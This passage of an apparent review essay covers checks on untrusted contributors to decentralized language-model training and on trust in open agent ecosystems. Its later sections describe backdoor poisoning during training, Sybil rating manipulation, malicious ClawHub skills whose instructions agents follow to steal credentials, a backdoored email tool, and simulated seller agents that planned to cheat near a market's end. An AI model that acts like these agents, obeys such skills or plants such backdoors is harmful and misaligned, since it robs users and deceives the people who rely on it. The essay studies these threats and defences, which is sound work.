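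Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025), in *TOPLOC*, instead designed a fingerprint that tolerates rounding and shows whether a worker used a particular language model to generate a text. They noticed that rounding mostly disturbs small numbers. In one test, they compared the numbers in a model's last layer when the text was generated with those when it was checked. Of the 128 largest numbers, 99.5% had the same order of magnitude (in powers of two) both times, compared with 91.5% of all 4,096.

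The worker therefore records the 128 largest numbers after every 32 tokens. It stores a polynomial that passes through them as a fingerprint, which takes 258 bytes instead of the 262,000 needed for the full record. The checker runs the finished text through the model and compares the resulting numbers with the recorded ones. It rejects the fingerprint if more than 38 of the 128 differ in their order of magnitude, or if the remaining digits differ too much on average.

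In tests with three models of 8 to 10 billion parameters, the method detected every change of model, instructions or numerical precision and never raised a false alarm. But those tests covered only specific kinds of cheating, and a tolerance for rounding errors might also let small deliberate changes go undetected.

Even rare false alarms would matter when money is at stake. A worker who does 10,000 jobs with a 5% audit rate faces about 500 audits. If one honest result in 1,000 failed its audit, an honest worker would have a 39% chance of losing its deposit at least once.

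Checking a text is much faster than generating it, because the checker can process all the words at once instead of one at a time. Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025), in *INTELLECT-2*, put the speedup at up to 100 times. In the earlier example, checking every job could cost as little as 10 cents per job, the same as repeating 1% of the jobs. Checking every job makes cheating unprofitable, and the system hardly needs a deposit.

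### Checking a stranger's answers

Jaghouar and colleagues used TOPLOC when they trained INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model, by reinforcement learning. The model attempted mathematics and programming problems, and training reinforced the attempts that succeeded. Strangers' computers generated the attempts, and trusted computers used them to update the model. Fingerprinting slowed the strangers' computers by only about 1%.

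A valid fingerprint still left several ways to cheat, and Jaghouar and colleagues added a check for each:

- A worker could write its answers with a small, cheap model, then run them through the large one once to get a valid fingerprint. The checker therefore looks at how likely the large model considers each token. Text from another model contains too many tokens that the large model rates as very unlikely.
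- A worker could save computing by ending its answers early. An answer must either reach the maximum length or end with a stop marker to which the model gives a probability above 10%.
- A worker could choose easy problems. A formula based on its address, the training step and its number of earlier submissions determines which problems it gets.

These checks cover text generation, which is easier to verify than training. The trusted computers did all the training, so the project didn't need a way to verify a stranger's update.

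### Judging an update by its effect

Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, describe a system for updates from strangers. Called Gauntlet, it measures how much each update helps the model instead of checking how the participant produced it. If $L(\theta,D)$ is the error of model $\theta$ on a small sample of text $D$, an update $\Delta$ gets the score

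$$L(\theta,D)-L(\theta-\beta\Delta,D),$$

where $\beta$ is a small step size. A positive score means that the update reduced the error. The scores vary a great deal from round to round, so the system uses them only to rank participants against each other. It keeps a running rating for each participant, much as chess players have.

Rounding differences between machines hardly affect this test, and participants can use better methods than the ones they received. Lidin and colleagues see this as an advantage over systems like *Verde*, which check that a worker carried out one exact computation. The test also takes little computation, because it needs only a few passes over small samples of text. In their experiment, the checker tested five participants per round.

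A participant could still get a good score by copying someone else's update. To prevent this, Gauntlet assigns each participant its own portion of text in every round, then checks whether the participant's update improves the model more on that text than on random text. The participant gets +1 if it does and −1 if it doesn't, and Gauntlet keeps a running average of these results, $\mu$. Someone who trains on the assigned text and passes 70% of the checks ends up with a $\mu$ of about 0.4, while a copier passes about half and ends up near zero. The final score is $\mu$ times the rating, so a copier's score is almost zero even if the copied update is rated highly.

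Payments are proportional to the square of the final score (after subtracting the lowest score in the group), which is meant to discourage people from joining under several names. Suppose someone has ten GPUs and the score grows in proportion to computing power. One participant with all ten would get $10^2=100$ units, while ten participants with one GPU each would get 10 in total. But more computing power usually brings diminishing returns. If the score grew with the square root of computing power, both arrangements would earn 10 units.

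The owner might do even better by training one update on all ten portions of text and submitting it under ten names. Each copy would have the rating of a participant with ten GPUs. The update would favour any one portion less strongly, so the comparison with random text would be harder to pass, but $\mu$ could remain positive.

Lidin and colleagues also acknowledge that malicious behaviour may not affect the score, and that a participant can do damage with one very large update before its rating falls. They reduce the second risk by scaling all updates to the same length.

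A zero-knowledge proof could in principle show that a participant ran the right program without anyone repeating the work or seeing the participant's data, so it would also work for a hospital. Ong and colleagues judged in 2025 that such proofs required too much computation even for generating text with large language models. Most also require developers to rewrite the model in a restricted form of arithmetic, which makes it less accurate.

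| Check | Main cost | Effect of rounding differences |
|---|---|---|
| Random audits | Repeating a share $p$ of the work | The checker must allow some tolerance |
| Majority vote | $2q+1$ copies of the work to cancel out $q$ liars exactly | The server must treat nearly equal results as the same |
| Dispute protocol | Two copies of the work | Results must match exactly |
| TOPLOC fingerprint | About 1% slower generation, plus a fast check | The thresholds allow for them |
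| Gauntlet score | A few tests on small samples of text | Almost none |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Too high for large language models in 2025 | None, but the model needs restricted arithmetic |

### Models trained by strangers

Lidin and colleagues first used Gauntlet to train Templar-1B, a model with 1.2 billion parameters. Anyone with an internet connection could join, and the Bittensor blockchain, a public ledger with its own digital currency, paid participants according to their scores. In each of 20,000 rounds, the system combined the updates of the 15 highest-scoring participants.

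The finished model did about as well as one trained conventionally for the same number of steps. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a text, both scored 51.0%. However, the strangers may have used more data. Lidin and colleagues estimate that the strangers' model was trained on 100 to 200 billion tokens, compared with 120 billion for the conventional model.

Jaghouar and colleagues report that INTELLECT-2 improved on QwQ-32B, which they describe as the best reasoning model of its size at the time.

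*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger version of the Templar project, which trained a model with 72 billion parameters on about 1.1 trillion tokens. The paper compares this model with two that other groups had trained over the internet with only approved participants, and with LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta trained in a data centre. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects, on which guessing would score about 25%.

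| Model | Who could take part | Parameters | HellaSwag | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Approved participants | 10 billion | 70.3% | 32.7% |
| Consilience, from Nous Research's Psyche network | Approved participants | 40 billion | 63.7% | 24.2% |
| Covenant-72B | Anyone with the hardware | 72 billion | 80.6% | 67.1% |
| LLaMA-2-70B | Meta only | 70 billion | 84.3% | 65.6% |

Open participation evidently didn't prevent Covenant-72B from becoming useful. But the model it matches, LLaMA-2, dates from 2023, so Covenant-72B is far behind the best models of 2026. The comparison with the other two internet-trained models is uneven, because they are smaller and Consilience was still in training.

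Anyone could take part if they had at least eight B200s, which are powerful data-centre GPUs. This requirement works rather like Douceur's puzzle, because every name has to deliver useful updates in the same short window. Someone who wanted ten of the 20 places in a round would need a lot of hardware, unless they found a way to reuse their work.

Lidin and colleagues counted at least 70 different participants over the whole run. They call this a lower limit because an account on the blockchain can change owners. But one owner can also hold several accounts, so the true number could be below 70.

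Pluralis ran its project from May to June 2026, mostly on consumer GPUs. It split a model with 8.6 billion parameters into seven stages, and each computer held only one. Volunteers could work only on the five middle stages. Pluralis ran the first and last itself, along with the computers that averaged the results. After 500 billion tokens, the model's error was 2.41. Avraham and colleagues compared part of the run with conventional training of the same design, which produced a slightly lower error.

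In their published algorithm, the averaging computers take a weighted average of whatever the workers send. Blanchard and colleagues proved that one participant can set such an average to any value, so the system depends heavily on keeping modified programs out. Pluralis also has alarms for sudden jumps in the error and saves a copy of the model every 500 steps. If an attacker got past the Authorizer's check, these would help Pluralis undo a crude attack, but perhaps not a subtle one.

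### What cheating came to light?

The technical reports contain only hints of cheating. In the 2025 experiment, Lidin and colleagues observed that scaling updates to equal length greatly reduced the influence of Byzantine participants, but they don't say how many attackers there were or what the attackers did. During the training of Covenant-72B, an average of 24.4 participants submitted updates in each round, and the system used an average of 16.9. It rejected some updates as poor or suspected copies, but it may have left others out only because it could use at most 20 per round.

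Pluralis turned away 3.3 million requests to join, nearly all of them because the run was full or the request was malformed. Fewer than 17,000 failed for other reasons, which included outdated programs, closed ports and invalid passwords as well as modified programs. The run's main recorded problem was unreliable connections. Avraham and colleagues tested how their system coped with computers that stalled or disconnected, and found that training slowed noticeably when fewer than about 85% of the expected workers completed an averaging round. That test doesn't show how the system would cope with a computer that stays connected and sends false numbers.

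The rewards for a serious attack on these projects were also limited, because the models were behind the leading ones and few people would have relied on them. If someone did plant a backdoor, it might not have been discovered.

### Correct work on dishonest data

Even a perfect check of the computation wouldn't rule out poisoned data. Gauntlet requires participants to train on their assigned text but lets them add more. An attacker could do all the assigned work and also train on documents that plant a backdoor, teaching the model to respond to a secret phrase. The update would still reduce the error on both the assigned and the random text, so it would earn a good score. Scaling it to the same length as the others wouldn't remove the backdoor. With 16.9 updates in an average round, the attacker would supply about 6% of each change to Covenant-72B. Souly and colleagues needed only 250 poisoned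 documents to plant a backdoor in ordinary training.

In INTELLECT-2, the organisers chose the problems, but the workers' computers ran the model's programs and reported a reward based on how well each program did. TOPLOC can confirm that an answer came from the right model, but not that the reported reward is correct. Another check requires the reward to lie within a plausible range, but a false reward could pass it. A checker would have to run the program again to be certain.

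Pluralis itself distributed the training text, which gave volunteers less influence over the data. An attacker would have had to falsify the computation, and repeating the computation can detect that.

Organisers can choose the text for a language model in this way because they already have it. A federation of hospitals, by contrast, exists because nobody else has the records. A hospital that had invented its patients could still prove that it had computed its update correctly from their records. Someone would have to inspect the hospital's files to find out whether those patients exist.

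## What do these results tell us about trust in open agent ecosystems?

An AI agent is a program, usually built on a language model, that carries out tasks such as buying a service, writing code or answering email. In an open agent ecosystem, agents with different owners can join freely and act on what other agents send them. Like the server in federated learning, these agents have to combine messages from parties they can't inspect. But the messages are mostly answers, ratings or software, so only some of the earlier results apply.

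Agents with different owners can pool information in at least five ways.

| Setting | Update | Aggregation rule | Server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voting or debate | An answer, often with reasons and a stated confidence | A vote, or each agent's own reading of the other answers | A coordinating program, or nobody |
| Shared memory | A note that other agents can search for | A search that returns the most relevant notes | Whoever runs the store |
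| Ratings and reputation | A score for another agent | An average, or a ranking | The rating system, or the agent that looks up the score |
| Registries of tools and skills | A published package of instructions and code | Search rankings, then one agent's choice | The registry |
| Federated tuning | A change in model weights | A weighted average or a robust rule | The training server |

If several companies train a shared model on records of their own agents' work, they are doing ordinary federated learning, so the earlier theorems and attacks apply unchanged.

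Shared memory works differently. Suppose the agents of several shops keep common notes on which delivery firms are late. A delivery firm's agent could mislead them by adding a false note that their searches return, even if honest notes outweigh it. Errors could also spread this way without an attacker. A comment in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, describes tutoring agents that reinforce each other's outputs and create echo chambers.

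A theorem about federated learning applies to an agent system that meets its assumptions. If the system doesn't meet them, support for applying the theorem's conclusion comes from experiments with agents or from analogy. The table shows which kind of support each result has.

| Result from federated learning | Does it hold among agents? | Support |
|---|---|---|
| One false value can set a plain average | Yes, wherever agents average numbers | Theorem |
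| A liar can look exactly like an honest outlier | Yes, unless somebody can check the answers | Theorem |
| Free identities let one party pose as many | Yes | Theorem, and experiment |
| Participants under-supply what they share | Plausible for ratings | Analogy |
| Distance between messages exposes crude lies | Only if the messages are numbers | Analogy |
| Honest participants want the same result | Not in a market | Experiment |
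| Liars stay below a known share of members | Not if they can keep rejoining | Experiment |
| Honest errors largely cancel out | Much less than independence would suggest | Experiment |

### Ratings that one reviewer can set

In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) studied ERC-8004, a public, blockchain-based system of identities and ratings for agents. Between its launch in January 2026 and 13 May, it accumulated more than 170,000 registered agents and 150,000 ratings on three blockchains. Its built-in summary function returns the plain average of whichever ratings the caller selects.

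The algebra from Blanchard and colleagues therefore applies directly, and one reviewer can set the average. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9. A single rating of about −155,000 would bring that average to 0, and the system would accept it because it allows values of up to $10^{38}$ in either direction. The range is so wide because reviewers can record anything from a score out of five to an agent's revenue in dollars, which also means many of the averages have no clear meaning.

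Restricting ratings to a scale of 0 to 100 would stop that attack but not a slower one. An agent with four ratings that average 80 needs four more ratings of 100 to reach 90. Most agents have few ratings, so the median agent needs only one more. On Base, the blockchain with the most ratings, submitting one costs about $0.0027. The median agent there had received $0.70 in payments that Xiong and colleagues could trace to it, which is 259 times the cost of a rating but still a small amount to steal.

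The system's one rule against self-promotion is that owners can't rate their own agents, but an owner can get around it by opening a new account. To look for this, Xiong and colleagues traced where each reviewer's account had first received money and flagged reviewers who shared a source. They flagged 73.5% of reviewers on Ethereum, 59.2% on BNB Smart Chain and 90.6% on Base. Honest strangers might also share a source, such as a currency exchange, so the figures could be too high. But the largest groups also worked through long lists of agents, giving them the same scores and labels, which suggests automation.

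Xiong and colleagues recommend aggregating ratings with a median or trimmed mean and limiting each reviewer's influence. But a median can tolerate only a minority of false values, and 92.6% of ratings on Base came from flagged reviewers. When Xiong and colleagues removed those ratings, 86.8% of the rated agents there had no ratings left, so a better aggregation rule couldn't recover their reputations.

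Another approach makes influence depend on relationships that are hard to fake. In *AgentValve* (2026), a protocol for agent payments, each agent sets a limit on how far it trusts another, and trust passes along chains of agents only up to those limits. Suppose honest agents extend a total of $50 of trust to an attacker's accounts. The attacker can open a thousand more accounts that vouch for each other, but the trust that reaches all of them from honest agents still can't exceed $50. This follows from a standard theorem that the most that can flow between two points in a network equals the capacity of the narrowest cut between them.

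*Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested ratings of this kind on records of 66 million agent transactions worth $6.1 million in total. It simulated attacks on the ratings that 813 buyers would see. Manipulating those ratings cost the equivalent of 20% of the buyers' total spending and was about 23 times harder than under a standard method based on similarities between buyers. The likely drawback is that an honest newcomer whom no trusted buyer has paid yet looks much like a false account.

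Ratings may also suffer from the public-goods problem, because writing an honest one takes effort and mostly helps other people. On Base, only 6.2% of reviewers had ever sent a digital-dollar payment of the kind that agents accept. Real customers may rarely leave ratings, or false reviewers may outnumber them. We can't tell which from this figure, so the theorem on catastrophic free-riding applies here only by analogy.

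### Sellers who plan to cheat

Robust aggregation is meant to recover the result that honest participants would have reached together. A buyer and a seller who are bargaining have no such result, even if both are honest, because each wants a different outcome, so there is no need to protect the average of what they want.

*Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026) simulated a used-car market with twelve sellers and twelve buyers, all of them language models. One deceiver controlled three, six or nine of the sellers and advertised poor cars as good ones. Whenever the reputation of one of these sellers fell below 0.3, the deceiver replaced that seller with a new one whose reputation started at 0.8. A limit on the share of bad participants is of little use when they can return freely under new identities.

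The buyers resisted deception surprisingly well. The deceiver took less than 5% of all revenue when it ran three of the twelve sellers, and 10 to 17% when it ran nine, depending on the buyers' model. But buyers also became more reluctant to buy anything, and bids per round fell from about ten to six. Honest sellers kept near-perfect reputations while those of false sellers fell to between 0.4 and 0.5, yet the buyers didn't use this difference consistently. Instructing them to compare each car's price, description and seller reputation cut the deceiver's share by about 30% when it ran six sellers. Karten and colleagues ran each setting only three times, and all the sellers used the same model.

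A market can also fail when no one lies. In one experiment, five firms sold the same product and could see some of each other's prices. When Gemini 3 Flash ran the firms, they undercut each other until 87% went bankrupt. The bankruptcy rate was 67% with GPT 5.4 and zero with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Every price was genuine, so a filter for false messages would have removed nothing.

Seller agents may turn dishonest without being told to. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) describes a simulated market where reputation was the only safeguard. When researchers probed the sellers' intentions, every seller planned to cheat near the end of the simulation, when a bad rating could no longer hurt it. Far fewer planned to exploit the delay before bad ratings appear (16%) or differences in the value of sales (23%).

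These were stated plans in a game with a known end, and most real markets have no known end. But a seller that can drop its identity at any time can choose its own last round. Reputation doesn't deter it from cheating in that round, although a deposit it would lose for cheating still could.

### Can honest agents outvote a liar?

Krum and norm bounding measure distances between lists of numbers, and there is no obvious equivalent for text. "Pay invoice 4417" and "Pay invoice 4471" differ by two swapped digits but send money to different places, while two correct proofs of a theorem may not share a single sentence. Agents can count votes when answers are short enough to match exactly, but for longer answers they need another way to decide which messages to trust.

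In *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025), each of seven agents gave an answer and a confidence score, then adopted the answer of any more confident neighbour. The group chose the answer with the highest average confidence. Even with six bad agents, the group got every question right when a separate classifier estimated each agent's confidence from the model's internal activations. When agents reported their own confidence, groups scored 90 to 100% on arithmetic but only 20 to 40% on safety questions. Each test had just ten questions, which Zheng and colleagues picked because strong models do well on them and weak ones do badly.

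The rule that liars must be in the minority comes from cases where the server has only the reports, like the ten reports in the section on filtering. Confidence gives the server extra information, so it can cope with a majority of liars, but only if they don't fake their confidence.

In *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026) tested how one bad agent affects a group. Each group had four strong honest agents, two weak honest agents and one bad agent that returned a weak model's answers and always claimed full confidence. On 100 mathematics problems, with every agent connected to every other, the bad agent lowered the strong agents' accuracy from 81% to 50%.

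Lee and colleagues propose that agents ignore what others claim about themselves. In their method, each agent scores the answers it receives, discards up to three that it rates below its own, and revises its answer using the rest. Under the same conditions, the strong agents' accuracy fell only from 81% to 78%. On a larger set of problems with smaller models, discussion also helped weak honest agents, whose accuracy rose from 42% to 55%.

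If an agent has at most three bad neighbours and the network has enough connections, every answer it keeps provably scores at least as high as the worst-scored answer from a reliable agent. But the agent assigns these scores itself, so the guarantee doesn't protect an agent that judges answers poorly. FLTrust has a similar weakness because it depends on the quality of the server's own data.

Four honest copies of GPT-5.6-sol, the most recent model in these tests, faced three bad agents on a set of competition problems. Before any discussion, the honest copies solved every problem. Their accuracy then fell to 10% with confidence voting and to 93% with the new method. A majority vote before the discussion would have scored 100%, because four of the seven agents already had the right answer. When honest agents are reliable and in the majority, it is safer to vote before the agents talk to each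 other.

Without a server to announce the result, agents also have to agree among themselves, which is the generals' original problem. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) asked groups of agents to settle on a single number within 50 rounds. The agents had no stake in which number won, but it had to be one that an honest agent had proposed at the start. Even without liars, only 41.6% of 600 runs succeeded. The larger of the two models succeeded in 67.4% of its runs, and just mentioning that there might be liars reduced its success rate from 75.4% to 59.1%.

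Adding a single liar to eight honest agents made their success rate collapse. The groups mostly ran out of time and rarely settled on a false value.

These were small models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, and more capable ones might do better. But the basic task doesn't require a language model. If no one lies and everyone sees the same proposals, a program that always picks the lowest one will succeed in the first round. Berdoz and colleagues conclude that groups of agents can't yet be relied on to agree. Their results are also a good argument for putting the aggregation rule in ordinary code instead of leaving it to a conversation.

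### When honest agents make the same mistakes

Suppose nine agents each answer 20% of questions wrongly. If their errors are independent, a majority will be wrong on only about 2% of questions. If all nine run the same model and always make the same mistakes, a majority will be wrong on 20%, the same as a single agent.

Real models fall between these extremes. A standard formula estimates how many independent votes a group of $k$ agents is worth when the average correlation between their errors is $\rho$:

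$$k_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}.$$

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven developers to judge how 1,000 pairs of sentences were related. The average correlation between pairs of judges was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to $9/(1+8\times0.391)=2.18$ independent votes. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only 2.6. The majority was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge and about 94% if the judges had erred independently. More sophisticated vote weighting closed at most 11% of the gap between 72.0% and 94%, even with access to the correct answers.

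Combining answers from copies of one model is almost no better than using a single answer. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested models on rough numerical estimates and found that the errors in two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.906, so thirty such answers were equivalent to only 1.10 independent ones. The errors of different models still had a correlation of 0.591.

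Choosing models from different developers reduces shared errors only slightly. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared 71 models on four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Having the same developer raised this rate of agreement by only about 2 percentage points, and by 7 points in a second set of 349 models. More accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, even when they came from different companies. The study of numerical estimates found no clear effect of model family.

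Voting also has a hard limit. If all the models in a group are wrong on the same questions, and those questions make up a share $\beta$ of the total, no method that picks one of the models' answers can be right more often than $1-\beta$. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves this from the fact that there is no right answer to pick on those questions. All 67 models in the study failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%. The average correlation between pairs of models had predicted only 2.1%, so measuring pairs can underestimate how often all the models fail together.

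A majority vote can also be less accurate than the best voter. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%. On some questions, then, the majority outvoted models that were right, much as a robust rule discards the rehabilitation hospital's honest report.

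The Byzantine theorems allow bad participants to act together, so they still hold when agents share mistakes, provided the number of bad participants stays within a limit. If seven of ten agents run the same model, they can all be honest and still exceed that limit on any question the model gets wrong. By analogy, an attacker who found a message that misleads this model could mislead all seven at once without controlling any of them.

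### What has gone wrong in agent registries?

A skill is a package of written instructions, often with code, that teaches an agent a new task. ClawHub is a public registry of skills for OpenClaw, an AI agent that became very popular in early 2026. In February, the security company Koi (2026) reported that 341 of the 2,857 skills on ClawHub were malicious. Two weeks later, Koi had found 824 malicious skills among more than 10,700.

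*Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) describes how attackers in the campaign gave their skills names that resembled popular ones, then inflated download counts and ratings to move them up the rankings. Once installed, the skills stole passwords, access keys and the contents of cryptocurrency wallets. Another security team linked at least 1,184 malicious skills to twelve accounts, one of which had published 677. To publish a skill, an attacker needed only a short file and an account more than a week old.

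Twelve accounts would have little influence on an average over thousands of participants, but an agent follows the instructions of whichever skill it installs, so one bad skill can do its full damage to everyone who picks it. As with the backdoors that Souly and colleagues planted, the number of malicious items matters more than their percentage.

A central authority eventually helped. *From Instructions to Exploits* (2026) confirmed 627 malicious skills among the 66,157 on ClawHub on 20 April. By 15 July, only 23 of them were still identifiable in the registry, and 19 of those were labelled malicious. The share of malicious skills was under 1% in April, compared with 12% in Koi's first count, but the two teams used different detection methods, so the drop may be smaller than it looks.

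The attacks were mostly conventional malware. *MalSkillBench* (2026) collected 703 malicious skills from ClawHub and found that 86% of them contained instructions for the user or agent to install a fake prerequisite. These attackers wanted passwords, while most of the voting experiments address a different danger, attempts to influence what groups of agents believe.

A case from September 2025 shows that a good record can be a poor reason to trust a tool. A developer with the username phanpak published postmark-mcp, which let agents send email, and passed it off as a product of the email company Postmark. Postmark, which had no part in it, states that the developer built trust over 15 versions and then added a backdoor. From version 1.0.16 on, the tool secretly copied every email to an outside server. Koi, which discovered the backdoor, writes that the tool had become part of developers'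 daily work by then. That claim is hard to reconcile with ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025), which dates the first upload to 15 September and the malicious version to 17 September. If those dates are right, the developer built that trust in only two days.

Attackers have since repeated the trick on a larger scale. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reported in August 2026 that attackers had copied existing skills and added code to steal credentials later. One family of these skills had 1.7 million downloads, though attackers on ClawHub had inflated download counts before. These attackers resemble a participant who trains honestly for a few rounds and then starts free-riding. In both cases, anyone who relies on past behaviour has to keep checking. A registry could do this by inspecting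 every new version before agents can install it, but *After the Party* (2026), a study of ClawHub's growth, warns against relying on a single security scanner's score.

### Better filters or fewer permissions?

Some researchers argue that interacting agents need their own field of research. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) argues that groups of agents create risks that don't exist, or are much easier to manage, with a single agent. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) makes a similar case and criticizes the relevant work as scattered across distributed systems, game theory, cybersecurity and other fields.

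The link to Byzantine faults is most explicit in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (2025), which predicts that malicious agents will multiply as open networks grow and therefore argues that agent systems should use robust methods from the start. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) instead proposes designing the markets in which agents meet, with auctions to divide resources fairly, "mission economies" to direct agents towards shared goals, and systems to hold agents accountable. This plan is meant to create the common goal that federated learning assumes already exists.

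Others doubt that groups of agents are a separate problem. One respondent in the survey of 272 experts said multi-agent systems were more a catalyst for other risks than a risk of their own. Another comment was that proper controls on individual systems could mitigate cyberattacks by groups of agents.

The ClawHub incidents support the case for such controls. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, blames them on the lack of separation between a skill and the agent that runs it. A malicious skill can use the agent's files, passwords and logged-in accounts without breaking into anything. Tighter permissions would limit the harm even when an agent trusts the wrong party. If the email tool had been able to send messages only to addresses its user had approved, it could not have sent the hidden copies.

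But permissions don't help an agent decide whom to believe. An agent with permission to spend $100 on a car inspection can still hire a fraud, and an agent that is only allowed to read a shared store can still act on a false note. Agents still need ratings, votes or their own judgement to decide whom to believe, and these have the weaknesses described above.

Contracts and legal liability could deter dishonest owners, as they do among banks in a federation, but only if someone can detect the lie and identify the person responsible. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* notes that no marketplace ties a publication to a verified identity, so nobody could have distinguished the twelve ClawHub accounts from honest newcomers in advance. Until registries verify their publishers' identities, victims will often be unable to find out whom to sue.
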